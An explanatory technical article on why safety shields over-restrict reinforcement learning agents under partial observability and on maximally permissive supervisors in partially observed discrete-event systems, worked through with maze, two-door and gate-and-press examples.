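# Why safety shields over-restrict agents that cannot see the full state, and how information-gathering actions change this

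## Shields, hidden states and belief supports

A shield is a program that runs alongside an agent and, at each step, lets it take only actions after which it can still meet a given safety requirement. Engineers compute shields in advance from a model of the environment, mostly for agents that learn by trial and error, where a single bad trial can do damage. The method is simplest when the agent can see the exact state of the environment. Often it cannot, because a camera has a limited range, a position estimate is rough, or a fault is hidden inside a machine. A shield that has to guarantee safety must then account for every state the agent could be in, so it may block actions that are harmless in the agent's actual state.

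*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes runs of shielded agents in Evade, a small grid world where an agent has to reach an escape door while a faster robot moves around the same grid. The agent sees only the cells near it, so once the robot is out of view, the number of places it could be grows. At step 25 of one run, the shield forbade moves south and east because the robot might have been close enough for a collision, although both moves were harmless if it was somewhere else. The shield permitted a scan, which shows the agent the whole grid but uses up its turn, and the agent scanned.

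Checking can itself be dangerous. Carr and colleagues also mention switching on a light, which is useful and harmless in most rooms but could set off an explosion in one with a gas leak. If the agent cannot rule out a leak, a shield that allows no risk of explosion has to block it from using the switch, so the agent never learns what the light would have shown.

### Between the agent and its environment

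In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly picks an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward from the environment, and adjusts its policy (its rule for picking actions) to collect more reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put a shield in this loop. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to pick from. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has picked and replaces it if it is unsafe. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review article in *Communications of the ACM*, preemptive shields are easy to add to learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Post-posed shields are generally easy to attach to any agent, but they can disturb learning if the algorithm credits the reward to the action the agent proposed instead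 of the shield's replacement.

A shield has to act well before anything goes wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. An open valve lets in one to two litres a second, up to one litre a second flows out, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. Their shield stops the controller from opening the valve whenever the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add six litres and fill the tank before the controller could close the valve again.

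The general method works backwards from the unsafe states. An algorithm marks a state as dangerous if, whatever the agent does there, the environment may respond by moving to a state already marked. It stops when a pass marks no new states. The unmarked states form the winning region, and the shield permits an action only if every possible result lies inside that region. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield interferes as little as it can. For any action it blocks, there is some environment consistent with the model where that action leaves a positive probability of violation, whatever the agent does afterwards. Both the method and the proof assume that the shield can observe everything its model needs from the environment.

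### States that the agent cannot see

The usual model for hidden states is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought from operations research into artificial intelligence. A POMDP has finite sets S of states, A of actions and Z of observations, and an initial distribution over S. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on s and a. The agent does not see s′ but receives an observation z with probability O(z | s′), and several states may produce the same observation. A POMDP also has rewards, which the shield does not use.

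Since one observation may fit many states, the agent has to draw on everything it has done and seen. A belief μ sums this up: μ(s) is the probability that the current state is s, given all actions and observations so far. Suppose the agent takes action a and then observes z. Bayes' rule gives the new belief. For each state s′, add up the probability of having been in some state s and having moved from there to s′. Multiply the result by the probability that s′ produces z, and rescale so that the numbers sum to one:

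μ′(s′) = O(z | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s) / N

Here N is the sum of the numerators over all s′, which is also the probability of observing z in the first place.

The belief support b is the set of states with μ(s) > 0, that is, the states the agent cannot rule out. It has an update of its own. From support b, action a and observation z, keep every successor of a state in b that can produce z:

b′ = { s′ : O(z | s′) > 0, and P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in b }

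This rule agrees with the Bayesian update because a sum of non-negative terms is positive exactly when at least one term is. A program can therefore track the support without computing the belief. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) uses essentially the same rule for games against an opponent, and calls the set the player's knowledge. Replacing single states with sets of states turns a game with hidden states into an equivalent game without them, though the new game may be exponentially larger.

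Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, use a maze of eleven cells that is small enough to follow by hand:

```
1   2   3   4   5
6       7       8
9       10      11
```

A corridor runs along the top, and three passages lead south from it. The agent moves one cell at a time and observes only which directions have an adjacent cell. Cell 10 is the goal, and cells 9 and 11 are bad. Cells 6, 7 and 8 look alike because each is open to the north and south.

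Suppose the agent starts in one of those three cells, with support {6, 7, 8}. If it goes north, it arrives in cell 1, 3 or 5. These cells have different openings, so the next observation reduces the support to {1}, {3} or {5}, and the agent knows where it is. If it goes south, it arrives in cell 9, 10 or 11, which look the same, so the support becomes {9, 10, 11}.

### The winning region and the shield rule

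A reach-avoid specification consists of a set REACH of goal states and a set AVOID of bad states. A policy is winning from a belief if, starting there, it enters AVOID with probability zero and reaches REACH with probability one. Probability one is slightly weaker than certainty. For example, if each push opens a jammed door half the time, an agent that keeps pushing will get through with probability one, although an endless series of failures is conceivable. Entering AVOID with probability zero, however, means that no possible run enters it, because any run that did would do so after finitely many steps, each of positive probability.

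The specification includes the goal so that the shield keeps the agent out of dead ends. A shield that only had to avoid bad states could let the agent enter a safe region from which it can't reach the goal.

A belief support is winning if some policy wins from it. A winning region W is a set of winning supports, and the maximal winning region contains all of them. The shield rule has the same form as in the case of visible states, with supports in place of states. In support b it permits the actions

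ν(b) = { a : every support that can follow b under a lies in W }

with one following support for each observation that the action can bring.

In the maze, the support {9, 10, 11} contains bad cells, so it is not winning. The supports {1}, {3} and {5} are winning because from each of them the agent can walk to cell 3 and then south to the goal. So in {6, 7, 8} the shield permits north and blocks south. If the agent is in cell 7, the shield blocks the step that leads straight to the goal. The agent can still go north, observe that it is in cell 3, and come back. It is then in cell 7 again, but its support is now {7}, so the shield permits south.

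Junges and colleagues prove that every subset of a winning support is also winning, because any state that can follow from the subset can also follow from the whole support. If a shield is built on the maximal winning region, ruling out states therefore never removes a permitted action and may add some. However, the union of two winning supports can fail to be winning if the policy that wins from one relies on an action that is fatal in the other. The union is sure to be winning only if a single policy wins from both.

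The maximal region can again be computed by elimination, starting with all supports that contain no bad state. Each round removes any action that could lead outside the remaining supports, then any support from which the remaining actions offer no path to a support containing only goal states. The process ends when a round removes nothing.

In Carr and colleagues' method, a state estimator updates the support after each action and observation while the agent is running, and the shield looks up which actions that support permits. The researchers also tested agents that received the estimator's output without a shield. This output can help an agent tell a room with gas from a room without, but it concerns only the past and does not stop the agent from touching the switch.

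A shield also cannot make the agent move towards the goal. The agent could pace up and down the top corridor forever without breaking any rule. To address this, Carr and colleagues make the mild assumption that the agent is fair, meaning that in any situation that recurs infinitely often, it takes every permitted action infinitely often. An agent that gives each permitted action some positive probability is fair. A fair agent under a reach-avoid shield reaches the goal with probability one, although the guarantee doesn't limit how long this takes.

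### Why the shield needs no probabilities

Two beliefs with the same support can assign very different probabilities. In the maze, one belief might put 98% on cell 7 and 1% on each of cells 6 and 8, while another might give all three cells equal probability. The shield forbids going south in both cases. Junges and colleagues state the general result in a lemma: if a belief is winning, so is every other belief with the same support.

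The reason is short. Take a policy that wins from μ, read as a rule from past actions and observations to the next action. Let f(s) be the probability that this policy ever enters AVOID when the true starting state is s. Its overall probability of failure is then

Σₛ μ(s) f(s)

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is zero only if f(s) = 0 for every state in the support. It is then also zero for any other belief with the same support. The same reasoning applies to the goal, because a weighted average of probabilities equals one only if every probability with positive weight equals one. The argument holds only if the tolerated failure probability is exactly zero. If the specification tolerated a failure probability of 5%, going south would be allowed under one of the two beliefs, where it fails with probability 2%, but not under the other, where it fails with probability 67%.

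The shield can also ignore the exact transition and observation probabilities. Which supports can follow, and whether an agent can reach the goal with probability one, depend only on which of these probabilities are positive. The shield therefore needs only the graph of the POMDP: which states can follow which under each action, and which observations each state can produce. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, describe a shield of this type as sound even though it discards the observation probabilities.

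Not needing exact probabilities is a considerable practical advantage, because a designer often knows what can happen in a system without knowing how often. Carr and colleagues show that, for a reach-avoid specification, a shield computed on a model with the right graph but the wrong transition probabilities is also a shield for the real system. If the specification only names states to avoid, the model may even include transitions that do not exist. These can add states to a support but never remove any, so they can only make the shield more restrictive. If the specification includes a goal, extra transitions are no longer acceptable, since one of them might be the model's only route to the goal. A model that lacks a real transition gives no guarantee in either case.

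A shield based on belief supports treats a remote possibility the same as a likely one. Carr and colleagues report that in Evade the shield blocks some moves that have only a very low probability of collision, and that agents without a shield rarely come to harm when making those moves.

Winning supports are also hard to compute. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) showed that deciding whether a policy can reach a goal with probability one in a POMDP is EXPTIME-complete, and the same holds for deciding whether a support is winning. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the size of the model, whereas polynomial time is enough when the states are visible. The number of supports also grows exponentially with the number of states, and forty states that look alike form about a trillion sets. Junges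 and colleagues therefore use a satisfiability solver to build a large winning region piece by piece that may not be the maximal one. A shield based on a smaller region is just as safe, as long as every support in it keeps a permitted route to the goal, but it may block more actions.

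## Two doors and a test: a worked example of what a shield blocks

The following constructed example is small enough to work out every permitted action by hand, and its features can be changed one at a time. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, one with a trap behind it and the other with the way out. The trap is behind the left door in state L and the right door in state R, and it never moves. The agent has four actions: open-left, open-right, listen and wait. Opening the door with the trap leads to the final state "caught", and opening the other leads to the final state "out". Listening reveals without error which door hides the trap, while waiting gives the agent no information.

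The example simplifies the tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues used to explain how policies in POMDPs behave. As in their version, what the agent observes depends on its last action as well as on the state. One can make the example fit the earlier definition, where observations depend only on the state, by splitting L into "L, just after listening" and "L, just after waiting", and splitting R the same way.

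At first the specification only has a set of states to avoid, AVOID = {caught}, so an agent that waits for ever has done nothing wrong. The supports {L}, {R} and {L, R} are all winning, because waiting is safe in each of them. From {L, R}, either door may lead to "caught", so the shield blocks both. Waiting leaves the support at {L, R}, and listening reduces it to {L} or {R}. The permitted sets are:

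ν({L, R}) = { listen, wait }

ν({L}) = { open-right, listen, wait }

ν({R}) = { open-left, listen, wait }

Suppose the trap is on the left. A shield that could see the state would permit open-right at once, but this one blocks it until the agent has listened, which delays the agent by one step. No shield with the same information could safely avoid this delay, because the agent's history before listening is identical in L and R. A shield that relies only on that history and permits open-right in L must also permit it in R, where it is fatal.

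### A test that can set off the trap

Now suppose that the agent has to listen at the left door, and that this sets off the trap if it is there. In L, listening leads to "caught". In R nothing happens, and the agent can conclude from its survival that the trap is on the right. The permitted sets become:

ν({L, R}) = { wait }

ν({L}) = { open-right, wait }

ν({R}) = { open-left, listen, wait }

Waiting produces the same observation in L and in R, so the support is still {L, R} after any number of steps. The shield would let the agent leave if it knew the state, but no permitted action leads from {L, R} to {L} or {R}. If the trap is on the right, the shield still blocks a test that would be harmless and would show where the trap is. Carr and colleagues mention an example with the same structure, a light switch in a possible gas leak.

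The shield blocks the test because the agent lacks information, and blocking the test keeps the agent from getting that information. A cleverer shield could not solve this without taking a risk, because every action except waiting leads to "caught" in one of the two states. A second source of information could solve it. For example, if the agent could also safely look through a keyhole, the shield would permit that, and the agent would no longer need to listen. Even waiting would be enough if the trap occasionally made a noise that gave away its position.

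### A test that is sometimes wrong

Suppose next that listening is safe again but right only 90% of the time. In state L the agent hears the trap on the left with probability 0.9 and on the right with probability 0.1, and in state R the other way round. If both states are equally likely at first and three readings in a row point to the left, Bayes' rule gives

μ(L) = 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³) = 0.729 / 0.730 ≈ 99.86%

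The support is still {L, R}, because its update only checks whether a state could have produced the observation, and each state can produce both observations. The shield therefore always permits listening and waiting, but never opening a door. Each reading multiplies the odds in favour of the side it points to by nine. Starting from even odds, a lead of ten readings makes the odds about 3.5 billion to one, and the shield still blocks both doors.

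Because the trap does not move, a state s survives the readings z₁, …, zₙ exactly when

O(z₁ | s) · O(z₂ | s) · … · O(zₙ | s) > 0

A product of positive numbers is always positive, however many there are and however small, so evidence that makes a state less likely without excluding it never removes that state from the support. Supports can still accumulate evidence that rules states out. With four doors and a test that identifies one more safe door with certainty each time, three tests would leave a single candidate for the unsafe door.

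A shield that allows no risk would still block open-right if it used the full belief instead of the support, because after three agreeing readings the action still fails with probability 1/730, or about 0.14%. The full belief helps only if the shield tolerates some risk, as Scarbro and Mangal's does by comparing a probability with a threshold.

An agent that weighs risk against reward behaves differently. In the tiger problem, listening locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time and loses 1 point. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100, so a guess at even odds loses 45 points on average. With one decision left, opening a door beats listening if the probability p of choosing the safe one satisfies 10p − 100(1 − p) > −1, which means p > 0.9. With no limit on the number of steps, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy is to listen until the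 agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. By Bayes' rule, the agent is then about 97% sure, so it meets the tiger in about 3% of openings. When they reduced the accuracy of listening to 65%, the best policy was to wait for a lead of five, which leaves a risk of about 4%.

A heavier penalty makes such an agent more careful, but no finite penalty makes it behave like the shield. With a penalty of M points for the tiger and one decision left, the threshold is (M − 1)/(M + 10), which is below one for every finite M.

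*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the tiger problem in which listening eventually reveals where the tiger is. Besides the two unreliable signals, listening has a small chance of producing a signal that can occur only when the tiger is on the left, or one that can occur only when it is on the right. The first such signal reduces the support to a single state, and a shield would then permit the safe door. If each attempt had a 5% chance of producing one, the agent would need 20 attempts on average, and the chance of still having no answer after 90 would be about 1%. A test that usually gives no answer but is never wrong is therefore enough for a zero-risk shield, while a test that is right 99.9% of the time is useless to it if both answers are possible in both states.

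If a designer modeled the 90% test as perfect, the shield would let the agent open a door after one reading. Starting from even odds, that door would have a 10% chance of being the trapped one. If the agent listened again and heard the opposite, the update would remove the last remaining state, and the shield would have no support to look up.

For some specifications other than reach-avoid ones, the support omits information the agent needs. Belly and colleagues give an example with infinitely many rounds. In each round, the agent can collect signals, each of which halves its remaining doubt, before it makes a move that is good in one state and bad in another. The specification requires infinitely many good outcomes but allows any finite number of bad ones. If the agent waits for n agreeing signals in round n, it has a bad outcome in that round with probability 1/2ⁿ. These probabilities add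 up to a finite number, so with probability one the bad outcomes eventually stop. An analysis based on supports finds no winning policy, because the support is the same after one signal as after a hundred.

### A passage that forces a choice

We now add a fifth action, enter, to the version where listening is safe and always right. Entering takes the agent down a passage to a fork, where it must turn left or right immediately, without listening or waiting. The trap is on the same side of the fork as it is behind the doors. We label the two possible situations at the fork L* and R*. Turning towards the trap leads to "caught", and turning the other way leads to "out".

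Suppose first that the passage is dark, so that L* and R* look the same. With support {L}, the agent can enter and turn right, and with support {R}, it can enter and turn left. With support {L, R}, it arrives at the fork with support {L*, R*}, where each turn is fatal in one of those two states. The shield therefore blocks entering from {L, R}, although it permits entering from {L} and from {R}.

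This rules out a tempting shortcut. Shields for visible states are much cheaper to compute, so a designer might take one and permit an action in a support whenever it permits the action in every state of that support. For {L, R} this means intersecting two sets:

{ open-right, listen, wait, enter } ∩ { open-left, listen, wait, enter } = { listen, wait, enter }

The result correctly excludes both doors but includes the dark passage. At the fork, the intersection of {turn-right} and {turn-left} is empty. The agent has to turn anyway, with even odds of ending up in the trap.

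The intersection guarantees only that each state in the support has some safe continuation, but the agent needs a single continuation that is safe in all the states it cannot tell apart. The visible-state shield permitted entering on the assumption that the agent could see where the trap was when it reached the fork.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield built this way for a simulated aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. A neural network turns each image into a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a probability the designer chooses. The shield permits an action if a shield for perfect perception permits it at every position in the set. The guarantee the researchers aim for assumes perfect perception from the next step onwards, which they call a best-case scenario. If no action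 is permitted at every position, the run ends in a "stuck" state, though the researchers suggest that in practice the system could take another reading, halt or alert a human operator. The agent at the dark fork has none of these options.

Weighting the states by their probabilities does not remove the problem. Scarbro and Mangal score an action by the probability that a visible-state shield would permit it. Entering the dark passage scores 1 under every belief because that shield permits it in both states.

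Seeing the state occasionally would not be enough either. Belly and colleagues give an example where the agent must choose the right move immediately after an unseen transition. It can win with probability one if it always sees the state, but not if each transition has only a small chance of revealing it, because the agent must move whether or not the state has been revealed. In their version of the tiger problem, the same small chance is enough because the agent can keep listening until the revealing signal comes.

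If a lamp at the fork lets the agent see the trap on arrival, entering from {L, R} leads to one of two observations, and the support becomes {L*} or {R*}. Both supports are winning, so the shield permits entering even though the agent does not yet know which way it will turn. The possible movements are the same as in the dark passage, and only the observation at the fork differs.

The shield accounts for the lamp because it checks a separate support for each observation that could follow. A shield that combined all possible next states would be safe, but it would get {L*, R*} with or without the lamp and needlessly block the lit passage as well. The lamp has to be reliable, though. If it showed the trap on the wrong side one time in ten, either picture could occur in either state, and the shield would block the passage again.

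### When the agent also has to get out

So far an agent could satisfy the specification by waiting for ever. Adding the goal REACH = {out} changes this, and with it the permitted actions in {L, R}:

| Version | Only the trap matters | The agent must also get out |
|---|---|---|
| Listening is safe and always right | listen, wait | listen, wait |
| Listening sets off the trap in L | wait | none |
| Listening is right 90% of the time | listen, wait | none |
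| Listening sets off the trap in L, but there is a lit passage | wait, enter | wait, enter |

With perfect listening, {L, R} is still winning, since the agent can listen and then open the safe door. The shield still permits waiting, because a wasted step does not stop the agent from getting out later. A fair agent, which takes every permitted action again and again, will eventually listen.

If listening can set off the trap, waiting is the only safe action. But waiting never gets the agent out, so {L, R} is no longer winning. The shield rule then excludes waiting too, because it leads back to {L, R}, leaving no permitted action. If there is a lit passage, the agent can leave without listening, so {L, R} is winning again.

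When listening is right 90% of the time, {L, R} is not winning either, but the agent can get out with a probability as close to one as it likes. If it listens until one side leads by n readings and then opens the other door, it succeeds with probability 9ⁿ/(9ⁿ + 1). In Belly and colleagues' terms, the objective has value 1 because these probabilities approach one, although no policy reaches it. If listening can set off the trap, no policy succeeds more than half the time at even odds, yet the reach-avoid shield treats the two versions alike.

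Junges and colleagues define a shield's permitted actions only for winning supports, so the shield offers no guarantee to an agent that starts in {L, R} in either of these versions. The designer can find this out before the agent runs, and then has to add a sensor, drop the goal or accept some risk. If {L, R} lies further along the route, the shield restricts the agent before it gets there. Suppose the agent starts in a hall and can either walk to the doors or take a long, safe staircase. A shield with the goal in its specification blocks the way to the doors, while one that only has to avoid the trap lets the agent walk up to them and get stuck.

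### Two general results

Both results concern a shield built on the maximal winning region W. The agent fails if it enters AVOID or, when the specification has a goal, if it never reaches that goal.

The first result, which also held in the maze, is that ruling out states never removes a permitted action. This is because every subset of a winning support is also winning. A policy that fails with probability zero from every state in the larger set also does so from every state in the smaller one.

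Suppose the shield permits action a in support b, and let c be a non-empty subset of b. For any observation that follows a in c, the resulting support is a subset of the one that would follow from b. The larger support is winning because the shield permits a in b, so the smaller one is also winning, and the shield permits a in c.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove a matching property for games by induction, showing that each step of the computation preserves it. They use it to save memory, because if every subset of a winning set is winning, a program only has to store the largest winning sets.

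The result compares two supports at the same moment. It does not imply that the shield will permit more actions over time, because a support can also expand, as it does in Evade when the robot moves out of view. It also does not imply that the agent can get the information that would narrow its support, as the dangerous test shows.

Second, the shield blocks an action in a winning support only if every policy that follows it fails with positive probability. Suppose the shield blocks action a in support b. Then a can produce an observation z that leads to a support outside W. Since W contains every winning support, every policy from this one fails with positive probability. The observation z also has positive probability, so the agent fails with positive probability whatever it does after a.

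Conversely, if the shield permits a, every support that can result has a winning policy. The agent can tell from its observations which of these supports it is in, so it can follow the matching policy and fail with probability zero. So the shield permits exactly those actions after which the agent can still succeed with probability one. This argument has the same form as Alshiekh and colleagues' proof that a shield for visible states interferes as little as possible.

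### In what sense the shield is too conservative

If the standard is zero risk given what the agent has observed, the maximal shield is not conservative, because by the second result, allowing any action it blocks would mean accepting some chance of failure. A shield built on a smaller winning region could be conservative, for example if it blocked listening because the solver had not yet established that {L} is winning.

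The maximal shield blocks some harmless actions that a shield with access to the true state would allow. Before the agent has listened, the maximal shield blocks both doors, including the safe one, because the agent doesn't know which is trapped. Opening either door would fail half the time, which hardly any designer would tolerate. Accepting a small risk would therefore not unblock the safe door, but a single reliable test would. In Evade, scanning serves as that test.

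After three agreeing readings from the 90% test, the agent is still not certain of the state, but the door that the readings indicate is safe now fails only 0.14% of the time. A zero-risk shield will still block that door, however many more readings the agent takes. The restriction now comes mainly from the zero-risk standard, since a specification that tolerated a 1% risk would permit the door after the third agreeing reading, though not after the second, when the risk is still 1.2%.

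For the dangerous test, the cause depends on how likely each state is. At even odds, listening is fatal half the time, so a shield that tolerated a 1% risk would still block it. If the trap were on the left only one time in a thousand, the same shield would permit listening, and an agent that survived would know that the left door was safe. The support is {L, R} in both cases, so the zero-risk shield treats them the same.

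## Supervisory control: when permitting an unseen event removes knowledge

Decades before reinforcement learning researchers used the term "shield", engineers were restricting systems they could only partly observe. Ramadge and Wonham founded supervisory control theory with a 1987 paper on systems that change through separate events, such as a machine starting or a part arriving. A supervisor follows these events and disables some of them so that the system never does anything forbidden. In 1988, two papers, one by Lin and Wonham and the other by Cieslak and colleagues, extended the theory to supervisors that observe only some events.

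A shield built on the maximal winning region permits every action that any safe shield could permit. Under partial observation, there may be no supervisor with this property, because permitting an event that no sensor reports increases uncertainty about the state, and the supervisor may then have to forbid another event.

### What a supervisor can observe and disable

An event is controllable if the supervisor can disable it, and observable if the supervisor receives a signal when it happens. An event can have either property without the other. A breakdown may trigger an alarm even though the supervisor cannot disable it. A supervisor may be able to lock a gate but have no sensor to detect someone walking through.

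After each signal, the supervisor chooses which events to enable, and it must include all the uncontrollable ones. It cannot make an enabled event happen. Its choice stays in force until the next signal, and any number of enabled unobservable events may occur in the meantime.

The theory describes a system G by its language L(G), the set of all finite event sequences that G can produce. Deleting the unobservable events from a sequence s leaves P(s), the part the supervisor sees. The supervisor cannot distinguish two sequences with the same P(s), so it must respond to both in the same way. Every language below contains all prefixes of its sequences, including the empty sequence.

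### A gate and a press

Suppose a gate leads to the area around a press. In state x0 the area is empty. Event u, a person walking in, leads to state x1. Event c, the press starting, is harmless in x0 but injures the person in x1. Starting the press also locks the gate, so nothing can follow c. The supervisor can disable both events, but it only receives a signal for c. It has four options at the start:

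| Enabled | What may happen | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| neither event | nothing | yes |
| only c | nothing, or c | yes |
| only u | nothing, or u | yes |
| both events | nothing, or c, or u, or u followed by c | no |

If the supervisor enables both events and someone walks in, it receives no signal that would lead it to disable c. Enabling only c or only u is safe, but enabling both is not. The supervisor that enables only c and the one that enables only u are therefore both maximal, though neither permits everything the other does. The safety requirement doesn't favor either one, so the designer has to decide whether the press or access to the area matters more.

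At the start, the support is {x0}. Enabling u expands it to {x0, x1}, even if nobody ever walks in, and c is not safe in that support. The supervisor can be certain that the area is empty only if it keeps the gate locked.

A sensor at the gate makes u observable, so the supervisor can enable both events and then disable c as soon as someone walks in. This supervisor permits everything the two earlier ones did and excludes only the fatal sequence, so there is again a single most permissive supervisor.

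Removing the lock also makes the most permissive safe solution unique. The supervisor can then no longer disable u, so it must always disable c. The conflict requires an event that the supervisor can disable but not observe. Yin and Lafortune (2016) note in *On the Maximally-Permissive Range Control Problem in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems* that the most permissive solution is unique if every controllable event is observable.

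The example also assumes that the supervisor changes its decision only after a signal. With a timer, it could enable c for a minute and then, if the press had not started, disable c and unlock the gate. *Supervisor synthesis under partial observation of uncontrollable events using full observation synthesis* (Goorden and Reniers, 2024) mentions a 2023 method by Hu and colleagues that uses such time-outs to detect that a system has come to a halt.

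### Why combining two safe supervisors can fail

Two conditions determine whether a supervisor can produce exactly a given language K. Yin and Lafortune (2014), in *A General Approach for Synthesis of Supervisors for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, define them as follows:

Controllability: if s ∈ K, σ is uncontrollable and sσ ∈ L(G), then sσ ∈ K.

Observability: if s, s′ ∈ K look alike, σ is controllable, sσ ∈ K and s′σ ∈ L(G), then s′σ ∈ K.

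Here sσ is the sequence s followed by the event σ. Controllability means that enforcing K never requires stopping an event that the supervisor cannot disable. Observability means that enforcing K never requires permitting an event after one sequence and forbidding it after another that looks the same to the supervisor. A supervisor that produces exactly K exists if and only if K meets both conditions.

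The two maximal supervisors at the gate produce the languages {ε, c} and {ε, u}, where ε is the empty sequence. Each language meets both conditions, but their union {ε, u, c} violates observability because the supervisor cannot distinguish ε from u, and c may follow ε but must not follow u.

A union of controllable languages is always controllable, because any sequence in the union comes from one of the original languages, which already contains every uncontrollable continuation of that sequence. Observability is a condition on pairs of sequences, and a union can create a pair with one member from each language, which was not checked in either language alone. At the gate, {ε, c} is observable because it does not contain u, and {ε, u} is observable because it does not contain c.

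The union of all safe languages would be the most permissive one, but it may not be observable. There may then be several maximal languages, as in the gate example.

### What normality restores and what it costs

The 1988 papers also introduced a stricter condition that does survive unions. A language K is normal if it contains every sequence of L(G) that looks like one of its own:

K = P⁻¹(P(K)) ∩ L(G)

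P⁻¹ collects all sequences with a given visible part. A union of normal languages cannot create a new conflict, because each language already contains every sequence with the same visible part as one of its own. The permitted behavior therefore always contains a largest normal and controllable language, which a designer can compute without choosing between alternatives.

However, a supervisor restricted to normal languages can never disable an unobservable event. Doing so would exclude a sequence that looks the same as the permitted sequence it extends (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013, *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*). At the gate, normality rules out {ε, c} because u looks like ε but is missing. The largest normal language is {ε, u}, so the gate stays unlocked and the press never starts. This is one of the two maximal solutions, but the designer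 can no longer choose the other.

The loss can be greater if there is a pit behind the gate, so that walking in is fatal. The obvious solution is to lock the gate and run the press, which produces {ε, c}. Neither this language nor {ε} is normal, because the supervisor cannot distinguish the fatal sequence u from ε. The only safe normal language is the empty one, which corresponds to having no supervisor at all. Yin and Lafortune's 2014 paper gives a less contrived example, in which the largest normal language is also empty, but their own method finds a maximal supervisor that lets a cycle of three events repeat forever.

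Cai and colleagues propose a compromise called relative observability. The designer fixes a reference language, and the test compares each sequence in a candidate K with all its look-alikes in the reference, whether or not K contains them. Because the reference is the same for every candidate, the union of candidates that pass the test also passes, so a largest one exists. If the reference is the set of all permitted sequences, the version with the pit yields {ε, c}, since the fatal sequence u is not in the reference. For the original gate, relative observability yields {ε, u}, as normality does. In tests on models of a guideway and of automated guided vehicles, relative observability permitted more behavior than normality, though it does not always give a maximal observable solution.

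*Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2023) notes that normality coincides with observability if the supervisor can observe every event it controls, so requiring normality then adds no further restriction. Goorden and Reniers regard the assumption that all controllable events are observable as not restrictive in practice, while Cai and colleagues point out that sensors may be too few, too expensive or broken. The assumption is easier to defend where the supervisor's own commands trigger the controllable events than where it only permits them, as at the gate.

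### Building a maximal supervisor from sets of states

Yin and Lafortune's method keeps every safe option and defers the choice between them. It works on information states, which are sets of possible system states and correspond to belief supports. The central structure is a graph they call the All Inclusive Controller, which has two kinds of node. In the first, the supervisor has just received a signal and must choose which events to enable. In the second, it has chosen, and the node contains every state the system could reach through enabled unobservable events.

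To build the graph, the algorithm first marks every state from which uncontrollable events alone can lead to a forbidden state. It then checks each possible decision in each information state. A decision is safe if no marked state is reachable through enabled unobservable events followed by at most one enabled observable event. The algorithm doesn't need to check further ahead, because the supervisor can always disable every controllable event after the next observable one.

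At the gate, the graph contains three decisions for {x0}: enable neither event, only u, or only c. It leaves out enabling both because that can lead to an injury before the next signal. Yin and Lafortune prove that a supervisor is safe if and only if all its decisions are in the graph. In the worst case, the graph is exponentially large. For a system with ten states and four controllable events, their bound is 17,408 nodes.

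A designer can extract a maximal supervisor by choosing, in each information state, a safe decision that is not contained in any larger safe decision. Yin and Lafortune (2016), in *On Maximal Permissiveness in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems*, call this strategy greedy and point out that enabling fewer events now may allow the supervisor to enable more later.

Their paper on range control gives an example with one observable event, o, and two controllable but unobservable events, c₁ and c₂. The system starts in state 0, and c₁ would take it to state 3. From state 0, o leads to state 1, where c₂ is safe. From state 3, o leads to state 5, where c₂ leads to a forbidden state. A greedy supervisor enables c₁ at the start, so its information state after o is {1, 5} and it must disable c₂. If a supervisor instead disables c₁ at the start, its information state after o is {1}, and it can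 enable c₂. The greedy supervisor is maximal, but it is useless if the system needs c₂ to do its job.

To avoid this, Yin and Lafortune let the designer specify a minimum behavior that the supervisor must keep possible. Before enabling more events, the algorithm checks whether the supervisor could still permit all of this behavior later, despite the extra uncertainty. It returns a maximal supervisor that permits the required behavior.

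A more permissive supervisor may also need more memory. In the example from their paper on maximal permissiveness, a cautious supervisor distinguishes state 3 from state 4 because the observable event a leads to one and b to the other. It enables c₁ after a and c₂ after b. If it also enables c₁ at the start, its information state after either event is {3, 4}, where enabling c₁ or c₂ alone is safe but enabling both is not. To keep everything it permitted before, it must still enable c₁ after a and c₂ after b, so it has to remember which event it observed. The researchers add this memory to the model by splitting states.

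Their main journal paper, *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Supervisors for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2015), adds the requirement that the system can always finish its task, similar to the goal in a reach-avoid specification. The method removes decisions that would make finishing impossible, picks a maximal supervisor from those that remain, and unfolds any loop in which the system could circle without finishing. It was the first algorithm to produce maximally permissive supervisors that keep the system safe and able to finish.

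### Research since 2025

Recent work still has to deal with the lack of a unique solution. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) uses normality for systems assembled from modules, because observability is not preserved under unions. In *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems*, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for maximally permissive supervisors when the requirement concerns predictions, such as letting an operator foresee a fault or keeping an onlooker from guessing a robot's destination. What someone can predict depends on decisions the supervisor has not yet made, so the algorithm makes an assumption about which states the system can reach later and allows only decisions consistent with it.

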